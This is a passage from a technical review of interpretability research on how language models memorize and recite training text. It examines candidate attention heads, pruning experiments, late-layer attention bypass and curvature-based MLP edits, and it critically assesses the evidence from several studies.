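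where $\ell$ is the layer, *c* the matrix and *d* runs over the weights in that matrix. They averaged the scores over 50 memorized and, separately, 50 non-memorized passages.

The value matrix of L1H2, which determines what the head copies, had the most striking score on memorized passages. If anything, the scoring rule favors larger matrices. This one has about 49,000 weights, while each MLP matrix has about 2.4 million, and the largest of 2.4 million numbers tends to exceed the largest of 49,000.

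Stoehr and colleagues then computed a second set of scores from what they call a contrastive objective. It rewards a higher loss on a memorized passage and penalizes any change in the model's predictions on non-memorized ones:

$$CO(\theta)=-L(x^{\text{mem}};\theta)+D_{KL}\big(x^{\text{non}};\theta,\theta_0\big).$$

$D_{KL}$ measures how far the predictions of the model with weights $\theta$ have moved from those of the original model, $\theta_0$. L1H2's value matrix again ranked first, and the paper treats this as agreement between methods.

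The two sets of scores agree almost automatically. $D_{KL}$ is at its minimum of zero when the two models are identical, so its gradient there is also zero. For scores taken at the original weights, the penalty term therefore contributes nothing, and the gradient of the objective is the gradient of the memorized loss with its sign reversed. Taking absolute values removes the sign, so the two sets of scores differ only in how the averages are formed. The non-memorized passages affect the gradient only after the weights have moved.

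Comparing gradients for memorized and non-memorized text also needs care, because the total gradient is smaller for memorized passages. The gradient that enters the network at the output is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token, so little gradient reaches any layer when the model is nearly certain of the right token. In an appendix, Stoehr and colleagues sorted passages into four bands by exact match length and added up the gradients for each attention block and MLP. As exact match length rose, the total shrank and a growing share of it fell in the lower layers.

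The paper describes the gradients of memorized passages inconsistently. According to the abstract, they are larger in the lower layers than those of non-memorized passages, but according to the caption of the main gradient figure, they are smaller in absolute value in those layers. The appendix supports interpreting the difference as a shift in the distribution of gradients. This interpretation also agrees with Eichin and colleagues' measurements on Pythia, in which the loss on memorized passages was most sensitive to changes in the lower layers.

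### A head that attends to rare words

L1H2 became known as a memorization head because of what it attends to. Stoehr and colleagues measured how strongly each head in layer 1 attends from the first generated token to each token of the prefix. In the sign-up form, L1H2 attended to words such as "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers". Heads 3 to 11 attended more to punctuation and common function words.

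The researchers ranked the tokens in every passage by frequency in their corpus, then summed the attention that each head gave to each rank over thousands of passages. L1H2's summed attention had a correlation of −0.97 with token frequency. Summing removes most of the variation between passages, so the correlation within any one passage is probably weaker.

More importantly, the correlation covers all the passages in the corpus, and the model recites only about 3% of them. The correlation therefore shows that the head attends to rare words in text generally.

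Stoehr and colleagues conjecture that the model might compute a signature of each paragraph as a "bag of its rare words" and use it to look up a stored passage. On this account, L1H2 gathers the unusual words of the prefix, and some later part of the network matches the combination to a stored passage and produces the continuation.

They did not test the conjecture, though it makes testable predictions. A bag has no order, so the model should still recite a passage after someone rearranges the prefix, at least if the last few words stay in place. Replacing common words with other common words should have little effect. The "email" result is a slight problem for the conjecture, because the word occurs twice in the prefix and the second "email", in "via email from", was still there when recitation broke down. The random token that replaced the first one may have caused the failure by entering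 the bag.

Studies that were not about recitation have also found heads that attend to rare words. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) examines models that translate English into Russian, German and French. In each, one first-layer head mattered far more to the predictions than the others in that layer, and it attended to the least frequent tokens in the sentence. In the models trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon word, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. For language models, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) reports that rare tokens influence other positions more than frequent ones do, and that this effect is extreme at every layer.

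Attending to rare words helps a model predict any text, because they carry much more information about its topic than "the" or a comma does. L1H2 could therefore be a general-purpose head that recitation also depends on.

### What the other evidence on GPT-Neo adds

Besides computing gradients, Stoehr and colleagues ran interchange interventions, which they call activation patching, on 50 passages. They ran the model on a memorized prefix and on the same prefix with its most damaging token replacement, swapped activations between the two runs at the replaced token, and measured the effect on the first generated token that had changed. These interventions identified components other than L1H2, as they acknowledge in their review of related work. A separate analysis of gradients at the replaced token found large values for keys and queries in layer 2. Yet in their limitations section, they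 write that the different methods point to similar components.

The disagreement leaves L1H2 without support from the only experiment in the paper that changed activations directly, but it doesn't refute the case for the head, since the methods measure different things. Stoehr and colleagues also didn't switch L1H2 off on its own. They fine-tuned the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, wherever in the network those were, although Eichin and colleagues cite them as having suppressed memorization by fine-tuning a single attention head.

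Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, studied the same model, GPT-Neo 125M, at a finer scale. They examined its roughly 32,500 connections, each of which carries the output of one component into a later one. They looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that account for at least 85% of the model's behaviour on a task.

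They collected 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model recites perfectly and shortened each prefix until the model stopped reciting. At that point the model is on the edge between reproducing the training text and generating its own, which let them study separately how it begins reciting and how it continues once the first memorized token is in place. They ranked the connections with a gradient-based approximation to interchange interventions, then replaced the activations that flowed through the top ones.

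The circuit for the decision to begin reciting a memorized passage had 141 connections. The smallest circuit for continuing one had 14, or 0.04% of the model's connections. Replacing activations in the 141-connection circuit also largely stopped the model from continuing passages it had begun, reducing the share of cases in which its top choice was the memorized token from 97% to 13%. Doing the same to randomly chosen sets of connections had almost no effect. The 14-connection circuit did not transfer as well to the decision to begin.

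Two of the checks count against reading these numbers as evidence that recall is highly concentrated. First, the circuits performed poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from a carefully matched passage. Second, interventions often failed to switch the model from the memorized token to its own alternative. On ordinary web pages, replacing activations in the 14-connection circuit left the memorized token as the top choice in 4% of cases and made the alternative the top choice in only 18%, compared with 82% when every connection was switched over. In more than three-quarters of cases the model chose neither, which looks more like disruption than like turning recitation off.

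Lasy and colleagues propose that memorization uses two mechanisms, a small "trigger" circuit that determines when the model recites and a more spread-out one that stores the text. L1H2 could plausibly be part of such a trigger, since it attends to the distinctive words of a prompt. But they mention the head only when reviewing earlier work and do not report whether their circuits include it.

### A head in the first layer of Pythia-1B

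Eichin and colleagues noticed that the gradients of recited passages align with one another throughout training, as if the model were learning something that all of these passages use. Until about step 20,000, most of this alignment came from attention in the lower layers. Their method could measure alignment only for whole attention layers, so they took the three layers with the most alignment and switched off each head in turn by setting its weights to zero.

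Removing most heads made little difference, but removing L0H0 left Pythia-1B able to recite only 5 of the 32 recited (often repeated) sequences and 1 of the 32 recollected (rare) ones. Unmodified models failed to reproduce 10% to 20% of the published sequences exactly, so Pythia-1B could probably recite about 26 to 29 in each group before the removal.

Loss on the control passages rose by about 0.25, which is about 28% higher perplexity ($e^{0.25}\approx 1.28$). This is far less than the rise of about 2.7 that Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro saw when they removed 729 random heads from GPT-2-XL, but it is a lot for one head. Eichin and colleagues, who report the 0.25 rise, describe changes below 0.1 from their smaller weight ablations as modest.

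The counts of intact sequences may exaggerate the loss. If errors fell evenly on all tokens, 95% accuracy per token would be enough to cut the count from about 27 to 5, and 90% would cut it to 1. The real errors are surely less even, but the model may still retain most of each passage.

The method of removal adds some uncertainty. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that a head may mainly add a constant to the residual stream, so zeroing it harms the model even if its output doesn't depend on the input. Eichin and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced individual weights with averages, but this is different from replacing a head's output with its average, which would keep the constant.

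### Whether an early head can be specific to recall

The three tests for a dedicated component are whether removing it stops recall, whether little else fails, and whether the text stays gone under other prompts. None of these tests has been run on L1H2 alone. The case that it is a dedicated component rests on gradients, attention patterns and a conjecture, and its broad attention to rare words already suggests that it does more than recall memorized text.

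L0H0 passes the first test, at least for 64 short passages in one model. Comparing it with other heads in the same layers gives stronger evidence than ablating L0H0 alone, because it rules out the possibility that removing any head would have the same effect.

The second test is harder to settle, partly because of where the head is. A head in layer 0 sees only the tokens themselves, so its output at position *i* is

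$$a_{0,h}(i)=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,W_h\,e(t_j),$$

where $e(t_j)$ is the initial vector for the token at position *j*, $W_h$ is a fixed matrix that combines the head's value and output matrices, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. In a Pythia model, the score behind each weight depends on the two tokens and the distance between them. (The formula leaves out a rescaling of the token vectors.)

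The head's output is a weighted sum of the prefix's words, close to the "bag of rare words" that Stoehr and colleagues had in mind. But the head computes such a sum for every text and cannot detect whether the model has memorized the passage as a whole. If anything distinguishes a recited passage from other text, it must be in later components that react to particular sums. This fits the freezing experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which a model could memorize passages while largely reusing the attention patterns it had learned from ordinary text.

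Other work describes early layers as doing general preparation. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes four stages of processing that recur across eight models. The first stage combines neighbouring tokens into representations that later stages refine. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines how twelve models join the pieces of a split word. In an early layer, a few attention heads pass a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last one, and the MLP combines the two. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds from GPT-2's weights alone that its first attention layer favours nearby, related tokens. All text, including recited text, needs this kind of processing.

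In *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026), a toy transformer with four layers of four heads depends heavily on every head in layer 0. After it learns an artificial task, zeroing any one of them raises the loss by 3.1 to 3.7, which the paper attributes to these heads' role in reading the input. Pythia-1B is much more redundant, since removing L0H0 raises its loss by only 0.25. But removing the head hurts recitation far more than ordinary prediction, which is the best evidence that it is special in some way.

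The low-layer attention head may be special only in the information it supplies. Ordinary prediction can often rely on grammar and the last few words, but predicting "TIME" after "via email from" depends on words much further back. A head that carries distant, distinctive words forward would matter most where the continuation depends on them, and recited passages are an extreme case. Removing it would disrupt recitation more than anything else even if it held no memorized text. To distinguish it from a dedicated memorization component, a researcher would need ordinary text that also depends on distant words, such as a story in which a name returns after a long gap. The control passages were not chosen for this dependence or matched to the recited ones for predictability. Eichin and colleagues also don't report how much the loss rose on the recited passages after the head's removal, so the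 effects on the two sets can't be compared directly.

The number of later components that use a head's output would be another clue. In principle, all 15 later layers of Pythia-1B can read what L0H0 writes, but being able to read something doesn't mean using it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures the possible connections from the weights alone. With *W* the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and *R* the matrix through which another reads from it, the coupling is

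$$C=\frac{\|RW\|}{\|R\|\,\|W\|},$$

where the bars denote the overall size of a matrix. *C* is near zero if the reader ignores the directions in which the writer writes. If the directions were random, $C^2$ would average one over the length of the stream, so any pair can be compared with chance. Wang finds that 70% to 89% of head pairs are far from it, some strongly coupled and others avoiding each other. Early heads thus don't simply broadcast to everyone. A dedicated head should couple strongly to a few components, which in turn should matter mainly for recall. A general one should couple to many. Wang's maps include GPT-Neo 125M, so this check is possible for L1H2. The maps describe channels that a model could use, and someone would still have to confirm which of them recitation does use.

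The third test remains open for both heads. Eichin and colleagues prompted the model with one 32-token prefix per sequence, and they state that the effects of their interventions on robustness and on other predictions are unclear. If L0H0 carries information from the prompt and the passage is stored in the weights of later layers, a longer prefix or one that begins further into the passage might bring the text back, as one would expect with any intervention on a trigger.

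### No such head in the larger models

Eichin and colleagues report that a single head could stop recitation in Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, but they found no such head with the same search in models with 1.4 billion or more.

Part of the change may come from the number of attention heads per layer. Pythia-1B has 8 and the 1.4-billion-parameter model has 16 at the same overall width, so removing one head from the larger model removes half as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because one head was enough in the 410-million-parameter model, which also has 16 heads per layer.

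The search also covers less of a larger model. Three layers contain 24 of the 128 heads in Pythia-1B, but 48 of 384 in the 1.4B model and 96 of 1,024 in the 2.8B model. Eichin and colleagues chose the layers by how strongly the passages' gradients align in them, and this alignment peaks higher up in larger models, so the chosen layers may not include layer 0. No single head among those tested stops recitation, but a decisive head could still exist elsewhere in the network. There is some reason to look in higher layers, since Dentan and colleagues cite work by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation and left performance largely intact.

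Eichin and colleagues suggest that the larger models have "a more refined and replicated mechanism". If several heads do the same job, removing any one changes little because the others make up for it. Removing many heads together should then stop recitation in models where no single removal does, though it is also more likely to damage the model's other abilities.

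## Recall spread across many attention heads

In a preprint from October 2026, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro searched for heads that a model doesn't need for a standard language benchmark, rather than heads it needs for recall. They removed all the unneeded heads at once and counted how many memorized passages the model could still recite.

### Choosing heads by what a benchmark can spare

The method multiplies each head's output by a gate that is either one or zero, and keeps the model's own weights fixed. A learned number $\alpha_h$ controls each gate. The gate is on when $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ exceeds 0.5, where $\sigma$ is a smooth curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. All the gates start on, with $\alpha_h = 5$. A hard switch provides no gradient for training, so the researchers use the switch when the model makes predictions and substitute $\sigma$ when they compute gradients.

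Training then minimizes

$$\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{gated}}-L_{\text{original}}\big)+\lambda\sum_h \sigma(\alpha_h),\qquad \lambda=10^{-4}.$$

The left-hand term is zero as long as the gated model predicts the benchmark text at least as well as the original. The sum adds about 0.0001 for every head that stays on, so switching off a head lowers the total if its removal raises the loss by less than that. The search ran for 1,000 steps on batches of eight sequences. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro kept the configuration whose loss on its batch was lowest relative to the original model's.

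They ran the search separately on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. For each benchmark, they chose heads on one part and measured performance on another.

### What happened to recitation

Removing the heads that GPT-2-XL did not need for predicting WikiText left 471 of its 1,200 heads. The number of passages it recited at *k* = 32 fell from 5,540 to 473, and its perplexity on WikiText improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Both Pythia models also recited far less while predicting WikiText slightly better. The table gives the share of passages that each model still recited at *k* = 32, and the average result of removing the same number of heads at random over five draws.

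| Model | Benchmark that chose the heads | Heads removed | Still recited, chosen heads removed | Still recited, random heads removed | Benchmark perplexity: intact, chosen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 10.08, 9.16, 146.82 |
| GPT-2-XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 20.5% | 6.0% | 25.97, 25.09, 91.38 |
| Pythia-2.8B | WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 14.4% | 21.6% | 7.56, 7.32, 18.30 |
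| Pythia-2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 35.0% | 36.6% | 17.35, 17.51, 33.24 |
| Pythia-6.9B | WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 17.5% | 23.8% | 6.90, 6.73, 17.20 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 36.1% | 37.5% | 14.80, 14.95, 29.40 |

In the Pythia models, the choice of which heads to remove mattered little for recitation but a lot for ordinary prediction. Removing random heads cut recitation nearly as much as removing targeted ones, and it raised perplexity by a factor of about two or more. Ordinary prediction seems to depend on a core set of heads that the gates can find and keep, while recitation suffers whenever enough heads are removed.

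The LAMBADA results are more informative about recall. LAMBADA is ordinary text whose last word depends on distant words, a control that the studies of low-layer heads lacked. Removing the heads that weren't needed for LAMBADA changed last-word accuracy by at most about half a percentage point in all three models, but cut recitation by 64% to 80%. The comparison is still uneven, because LAMBADA scores one word per passage and recitation requires 32 correct tokens in a row. If errors were spread evenly across tokens, an accuracy of about 93% per token would be enough to explain GPT-2-XL's drop from 5,540 passages to 473.

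### Problems with the evidence

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that selecting heads with WikiText and with LAMBADA gave different sets, and that removing either set suppressed recitation. They conclude that no narrow group of heads holds the memorized text. But the two sets can overlap, and in GPT-2-XL they must share at least 87 heads, because 729 and 558 add up to more than the model's 1,200 heads. A few heads in the overlap could be responsible for recitation, and the researchers report neither the overlap nor the layers that the removed heads came from. Eichin and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. They found no single head that stopped recitation in Pythia models of 1.4 billion parameters or more, although they searched only three layers per model.

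The random control also has a problem. For GPT-2-XL, the average number of passages recited after random removal is 140 at *k* = 16, 330 at *k* = 32 and 910 at *k* = 50, whether the researchers removed 729 heads or 558. Separate runs would almost never produce identical averages three times. One set of counts probably ended up in both tables by mistake, but the paper contains no explanation, so it is unclear which comparison the numbers belong to. The Pythia counts differ between the two experiments, as expected.

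A smaller question is why the unmodified models recited all 20,000 sampled Pythia passages at each of the three values of *k*. The public list the passages came from covers only *k* = 32, and Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce all the sequences they took from it. The researchers who chose the sample may have kept only passages the models recited at all three values, but they don't describe doing this.

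Performance is a more serious concern, because Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report it only on the benchmark used to choose the heads. They give no LAMBADA score for the model pruned on WikiText, or vice versa. GPT-2-XL's perplexity on WikiText improved after it lost 61% of its heads, which probably means the model became more specialized in Wikipedia and worse at predicting other text. At least 171 of the heads removed in the WikiText search were kept in the LAMBADA search.

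This matters for recall because memorized passages are often very unlike Wikipedia articles. The Pile contains program code, licences and lists, and the researchers mention no filter for passages that follow a pattern. A head that matches brackets or continues a repeated line would help little on encyclopedia prose, so the gates could remove it. The model would then recite less code because it had become worse at code in general. Measuring how well the pruned models predict unmemorized code would show whether this happened.

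Removing the heads also doesn't seem to erase the memorized text. Pruned GPT-2-XL recited 5.6% of its passages at *k* = 16 but 23% at *k* = 50, where the prompt and the required continuation were both three times as long. The extra context may make up for some of the missing heads, though the two tests used different passages and the Pythia models show no such steady rise. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts or random sampling might recover more, and they call pruning a way to reduce recitation while the model runs, since it leaves the remaining weights unchanged.

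### Heads that attend to one position

To explain the drop, the researchers start from theoretical results on simplified, attention-only transformers, in which heads act as a memory whose capacity grows with the number of heads. The effect depends on saturation, which occurs when one position's score is so far above the rest that it takes nearly all of a head's attention weight. The head then copies the information at that position almost unmixed. In a 50-token text, a position has to score about 6.8 higher than the 49 other positions, if their scores are equal, to receive 95% of the weight, the threshold Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro use.

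Attention heads saturated 1.76 times as often on memorized passages as on unmemorized ones in GPT-2-XL, and 1.40 times as often in Pythia-2.8B. Saturated heads were also more likely to put their largest weight on the same position as one another when the text was memorized. The researchers propose that many heads copying from one place add up to a strong push toward a single next token.

The margin, the gap between the scores of the model's top two candidates for the next token, shows the size of that push. In Pythia-2.8B the average margin was 8.79 on memorized passages and 2.01 on others. A margin of 8.79 makes the top candidate about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up, and a margin of 2.01 about 7 times. After pruning, the average margin fell to 3.60 on memorized passages and barely changed on others, at 1.86. In GPT-2-XL, the margin on memorized passages similarly fell from 7.68 to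 3.86.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suggest that the lower confidence makes the model leave the memorized passage more often. Leaving the passage could also lower the measured confidence. They average the margin over all generated positions, and if these include positions after the model's first mistake, when it is no longer reciting, the average will drop toward the value for ordinary text even if confidence on the memorized stretch hasn't changed. In Pythia-2.8B, the average would be about 3.60 if one-quarter of positions had the old memorized margin and three-quarters had the ordinary one. Measuring the margin with the correct passage supplied at every step would separate the two explanations.

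The heads that remain after pruning spread their attention more widely. The researchers measure this with entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few positions and high when it spreads its weight over many. Average entropy per head on memorized text rose from about 2.08 to 3.65 in Pythia-2.8B. Some of this rise could come from the removal of sharply focused heads. The researchers reject that explanation because their search for gates did not use entropy, but the heads that can be removed without hurting a benchmark score might happen to be sharply focused. Removal can't explain the whole rise, however. In Pythia-2.8B, the 628 remaining heads have a combined entropy of 2,290, while all 1,024 heads together had 2,130 before pruning. Since entropy is never negative, the remaining heads had a combined entropy of at most 2,130 before pruning, so they must have become less focused,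 though by an unknown amount.

These results don't show that saturation causes recall. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their account correlational and leave causal tests for later. They also haven't checked how much of the reduced agreement comes from having fewer saturated heads. Any highly predictable text might produce sharp attention and large margins, and passages that a model recites perfectly are by definition highly predictable for that model.

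### Different heads for different kinds of text

Recall could be spread over many heads because every passage uses many of them, or because different passages use different ones. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) partly supports the second explanation. It ranks heads by how much ablating them affects memorized examples from each of several text domains, then compares the top 20% across examples and domains. Examples from the same domain mostly share their important heads, and they share more in larger models. Important heads overlap less between domains, and this overlap shrinks as models grow.

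A few heads are still important in almost every domain. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, around 1.4% of heads rank in the top fifth for every domain. If the rankings were unrelated, only about 0.03% would do so across five domains, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. Heads needed for all text, memorized or not, would also rank high in every domain, so these heads may not be specific to memorization, though the paper treats them as crucial to it. In the pruning experiments, the gates would have kept heads needed for all text, because removing them would have hurt performance on WikiText too.

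Eichin and colleagues ranked individual weights by how much each weight's changes during training had lowered the loss on their 64 memorized passages, then set the highest-ranked weights to zero. In Pythia-1B, zeroing about two in 100,000 weights (roughly 20,000) was enough to stop recitation, and it changed the loss on control passages by less than 0.1. They left out the input embeddings, which turn each token into its first vector, because ablating those damaged everything. Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers.

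The same approach worked in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, including sizes at which Eichin and colleagues found no decisive head. Recall in those models may therefore involve many heads but depend on a small fraction of their weights. However, the researchers selected the weights using the same 64 passages on which they then tested recall, so the weights may do nothing for other passages.

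### Bypassing attention in the last layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention one layer at a time. They replaced the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which mix the values $v_j$ from different positions, with a fixed pattern in which every position attends only to itself:

$$\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j \;\longrightarrow\; v_i .$$

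No information moves between positions in that layer, but its output stays on a usual scale. In a blog post with the same title, Menta explains that setting the output to zero instead disturbs later layers so much that the model produces gibberish.

Menta and colleagues bypassed attention in individual layers of six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and tested each modified model on 15,000 passages that the original could recite. Bypassing attention in an early layer brought recitation to zero, but the model no longer wrote coherent text. They report that in all six models, bypassing it in a layer from the last quarter of the network (starting at about layer 18 of 24 in GPT-Neo 1.3B) greatly reduced recitation and left scores on tests of reasoning, translation and question answering close to the original.

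This is a stronger check on general ability than the one in the pruning study, because Menta and colleagues did not use the benchmarks to decide what to remove. But many question-answering tests require only one short answer, so a model can pass them while being slightly worse at every token. Translation is a better test because it requires longer output, but it doesn't require one exact wording as recitation does.

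The experiment provides little evidence about individual heads, since each bypass disables all the heads in a layer. Menta writes that testing them one by one would take too much computation and make the results harder to interpret. In each late layer, recall could depend on one head or on many.

### Guessing with early attention, recalling with late attention

In small models, a head in the first or second layer appears to matter most for recall, but Menta and colleagues could reduce recitation without much other damage only by intervening in the last quarter of the network. Dentan and colleagues propose that the two groups of researchers studied different kinds of memorized text.

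Dentan and colleagues divide the passages a model recites into those it guesses and those it recalls. A passage counts as guessed if its continuation shares enough word sequences with its prefix, with the thresholds set so that the prefix constrains roughly half of the continuation. All other recited passages count as recalled, however often they occur in the training data. The researchers compared 54 ways of sorting the passages, and the two that best matched the models' attention patterns ignored the number of copies.

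To locate each kind, they worked backwards through the image-recognition networks that they had trained to sort the attention patterns. For each passage they computed which attention weights pushed the network toward the correct class, subtracted the average push toward the other classes, and averaged what remained over all passages of the class. In Pythia 12B, which has 36 layers, they found three different profiles:

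- For guessed passages, the decisive attention peaks at layer 6 and links the text to similar stretches of the prefix, as one would expect of repetition.
- For recalled passages, it peaks in the final layer and links each token to the few tokens just before it.
- For text the model has not memorized, it is strongest in the middle layers.

On this account, bypassing late attention hurts recall but spares general ability because recalled passages depend on short-range links in the last layers, while ordinary text depends more on the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the passages in which Stoehr and colleagues had found their low-layer head were program code. Code's strict syntax makes much of a continuation guessable, so Dentan and colleagues regard the head as real but unlikely to matter for all forms of memorization.

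The explanation fits Menta and colleagues' results well, those of Stoehr and colleagues moderately well, and Eichin and colleagues' result poorly. Eichin and colleagues removed code and repetitive sequences before their analysis, so most of their passages should count as recalled, yet ablating one head in the first layer of Pythia-1B prevented the model from reciting almost any of them. Model size could account for some of the conflict, because the effect disappeared at 1.4 billion parameters and Dentan and colleagues studied no model smaller than 2.8 billion.

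Their subtraction method suggests another explanation. A layer equally important to recalled and ordinary text gets a low score for both, because it does not help tell them apart. Early attention can therefore be essential to recall without appearing in the profile for recalled passages. This would fit Menta and colleagues' early-layer results, in which recitation and coherent text disappeared together.

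Dentan and colleagues also keep only the strongest attention in each layer or its average over heads, so their profiles can't show whether recalled passages use one late head or dozens. They did not ablate anything, but they suggest repeating Menta and colleagues' bypass separately on guessed and recalled passages. If they are right, the model should still reproduce most guessed passages when its last layers are bypassed, and the heads that can be pruned without hurting performance on WikiText should come mostly from the early and late layers.

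## MLP weights and the directions that few inputs use

The freezing experiment by Huang and colleagues showed that Pythia-160M can memorize passages by changing only its MLPs, if the passages appear often enough. MLPs may be better at storing text than attention heads, or there may just be more MLP weights to adjust. Unfreezing only half of the MLP weights would help distinguish these explanations.

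The rate of repetition matters too. The MLPs were enough on their own when the text occurred once in 10,000 sequences, but not when it occurred once in 50,000. Text that the 160M model had memorized in its original training occurred about once in 25,000 sequences, which is between those rates, so both kinds of weights probably change in real training.

### Early work on idioms

Some of the first evidence that MLPs matter for recall came from idioms. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, wanted text that a model could complete only from memory. Nothing in "play it by" suggests "ear" to someone who hasn't heard the phrase. They collected 814 English idioms of at least four words, after discarding those whose last word other models could guess from part of the phrase. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of them.

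For each idiom, the researchers converted the model's internal state after every layer into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. Recall had two phases. In the lower layers, the correct word rose from a rank in the thousands to near the top of the candidates, while its probability stayed close to zero. In GPT-2 large, this lasted until about layer 20 of 36. The probability then increased sharply to more than 0.6, compared with about 0.2 for snippets of Wikipedia.

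They then removed most of the MLP output in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium and checked whether this changed the predicted word for 100 memorized idioms. Removing it in the first layer changed the prediction every time. The effect fell steeply over the first ten of the 24 layers, and removing MLP output in the upper layers rarely changed the word.

The experiment has no matching test on ordinary text, which makes the first-layer result hard to interpret. Early layers prepare every input for the rest of the network, so removing nearly all of an early MLP's output would probably disrupt any prediction. An idiom also differs from a recited page because it is short and common, and the model has to recall only one word of it. Haviv and colleagues showed that early MLPs are necessary for recalling idioms, but not that recall needs them more than other predictions do.

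### Why sharp directions look flat on average

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) splits each MLP weight matrix into directions and estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each direction across ordinary text, rather than looking for the neurons involved in reciting a particular passage. The main experiments use OLMo-2, a family of open models with public training data.

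Their measure is curvature. If a small change $\Delta$ to the weights barely affects the model's predictions, the loss is flat in that direction, and if the predictions change quickly, the loss is sharply curved. The average mismatch between the old and new predictions is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where *F* is the Fisher information matrix, a table with one row and one column for every weight.

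Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, so a small change to the weights makes the model lose the text. But when Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many texts, they found that the directions used for recitation were flatter than those used for general skills.

The reversal happens because averaging over many inputs dilutes curvature that comes from only one of them. Suppose 1,000 inputs pass through a matrix. One direction has a curvature of 1 for every input, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and zero for the other 999 inputs, so its average is 0.1. The second direction is a hundred times sharper than the first for that passage but ten times flatter on average. Merullo and colleagues write that such directions "largely cancel in the average", but dilution is a better description, because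 the curvatures in *F* are averages of squares and can't be negative.

In real training data the dilution is much stronger. Text that Pythia 6.9B had memorized occurred about nine times per million sequences. To have the same average sharpness as a direction that mattered to a tenth of all sequences, a direction that mattered only to one such passage would have to be about 11,000 times sharper on the sequences where it mattered.

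Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature from about 20 million tokens, the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 of Pythia's 2,048-token sequences. If memorized text is about as rare in OLMo-2's training data as in Pythia's, a typical memorized passage had less than a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sample. The method can therefore find the directions used in reciting memorized passages without processing those passages, because these directions are among those the sample hardly uses.

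### Splitting a matrix and deleting part of it

The full table *F* is far too large to compute. A matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, so its part of *F* would have nearly two quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues use a standard approximation called K-FAC, which replaces that part with two much smaller tables, one for the input side of the matrix and one for the output side. For this matrix, the two tables have about 137 million entries in total. *CrispEdit* (2026), a method for editing facts in models, also uses K-FAC to reduce memory use.

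The edit works as follows:

1. The researchers run the sample text through the model. At every position they record the activations *a* that enter the matrix and the gradient *g* of the loss at its output. They compute that loss against a token drawn from the model's own predictions, so they need no labels.
2. They average the products of these values into two tables, $A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}]$ and $G=\mathbb{E}[gg^{\top}]$.
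3. They compute the eigenvectors of each table. An eigenvector $v_j$ of *A* is a pattern of input activations, and its eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly typical text produces that pattern. An eigenvector $u_i$ of *G* is a pattern in the output, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the loss reacts to that pattern.
4. They rewrite the weight matrix as a sum over all pairs of patterns, $W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top}$, where the coefficient $C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$ measures how strongly the matrix turns input pattern *j* into output pattern *i*.
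5. They rank the pairs by the product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and keep them from the top until the kept pairs account for a chosen share of the total. They set all other coefficients to zero.

The product $\lambda_i\mu_j$ estimates curvature because of what happens when someone adds a small amount $\varepsilon$ of one pair to the matrix. The output for an input *a* shifts by $\varepsilon(v_j\cdot a)u_i$, and the loss changes by about $\varepsilon(g\cdot u_i)(v_j\cdot a)$. Averaging the square of this change, without the $\varepsilon$, gives

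$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u_i)^2(v_j\cdot a)^2\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[(g\cdot u_i)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(v_j\cdot a)^2\big]=\lambda_i\mu_j .$$

The approximation assumes that the strength of an input pattern and the reaction to an output pattern are unrelated.

For example, suppose *G* has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and *A* has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The four products sum to 50. The coefficients below are made up, and the last column is $\tfrac12 C_{ij}^2\lambda_i\mu_j$, the mismatch in predictions that the curvature formula gives for deleting the pair.

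| Output pattern, input pattern | Product | Running share of the total | Coefficient | Cost of deleting the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 36 | 72% | 2 | 72 |
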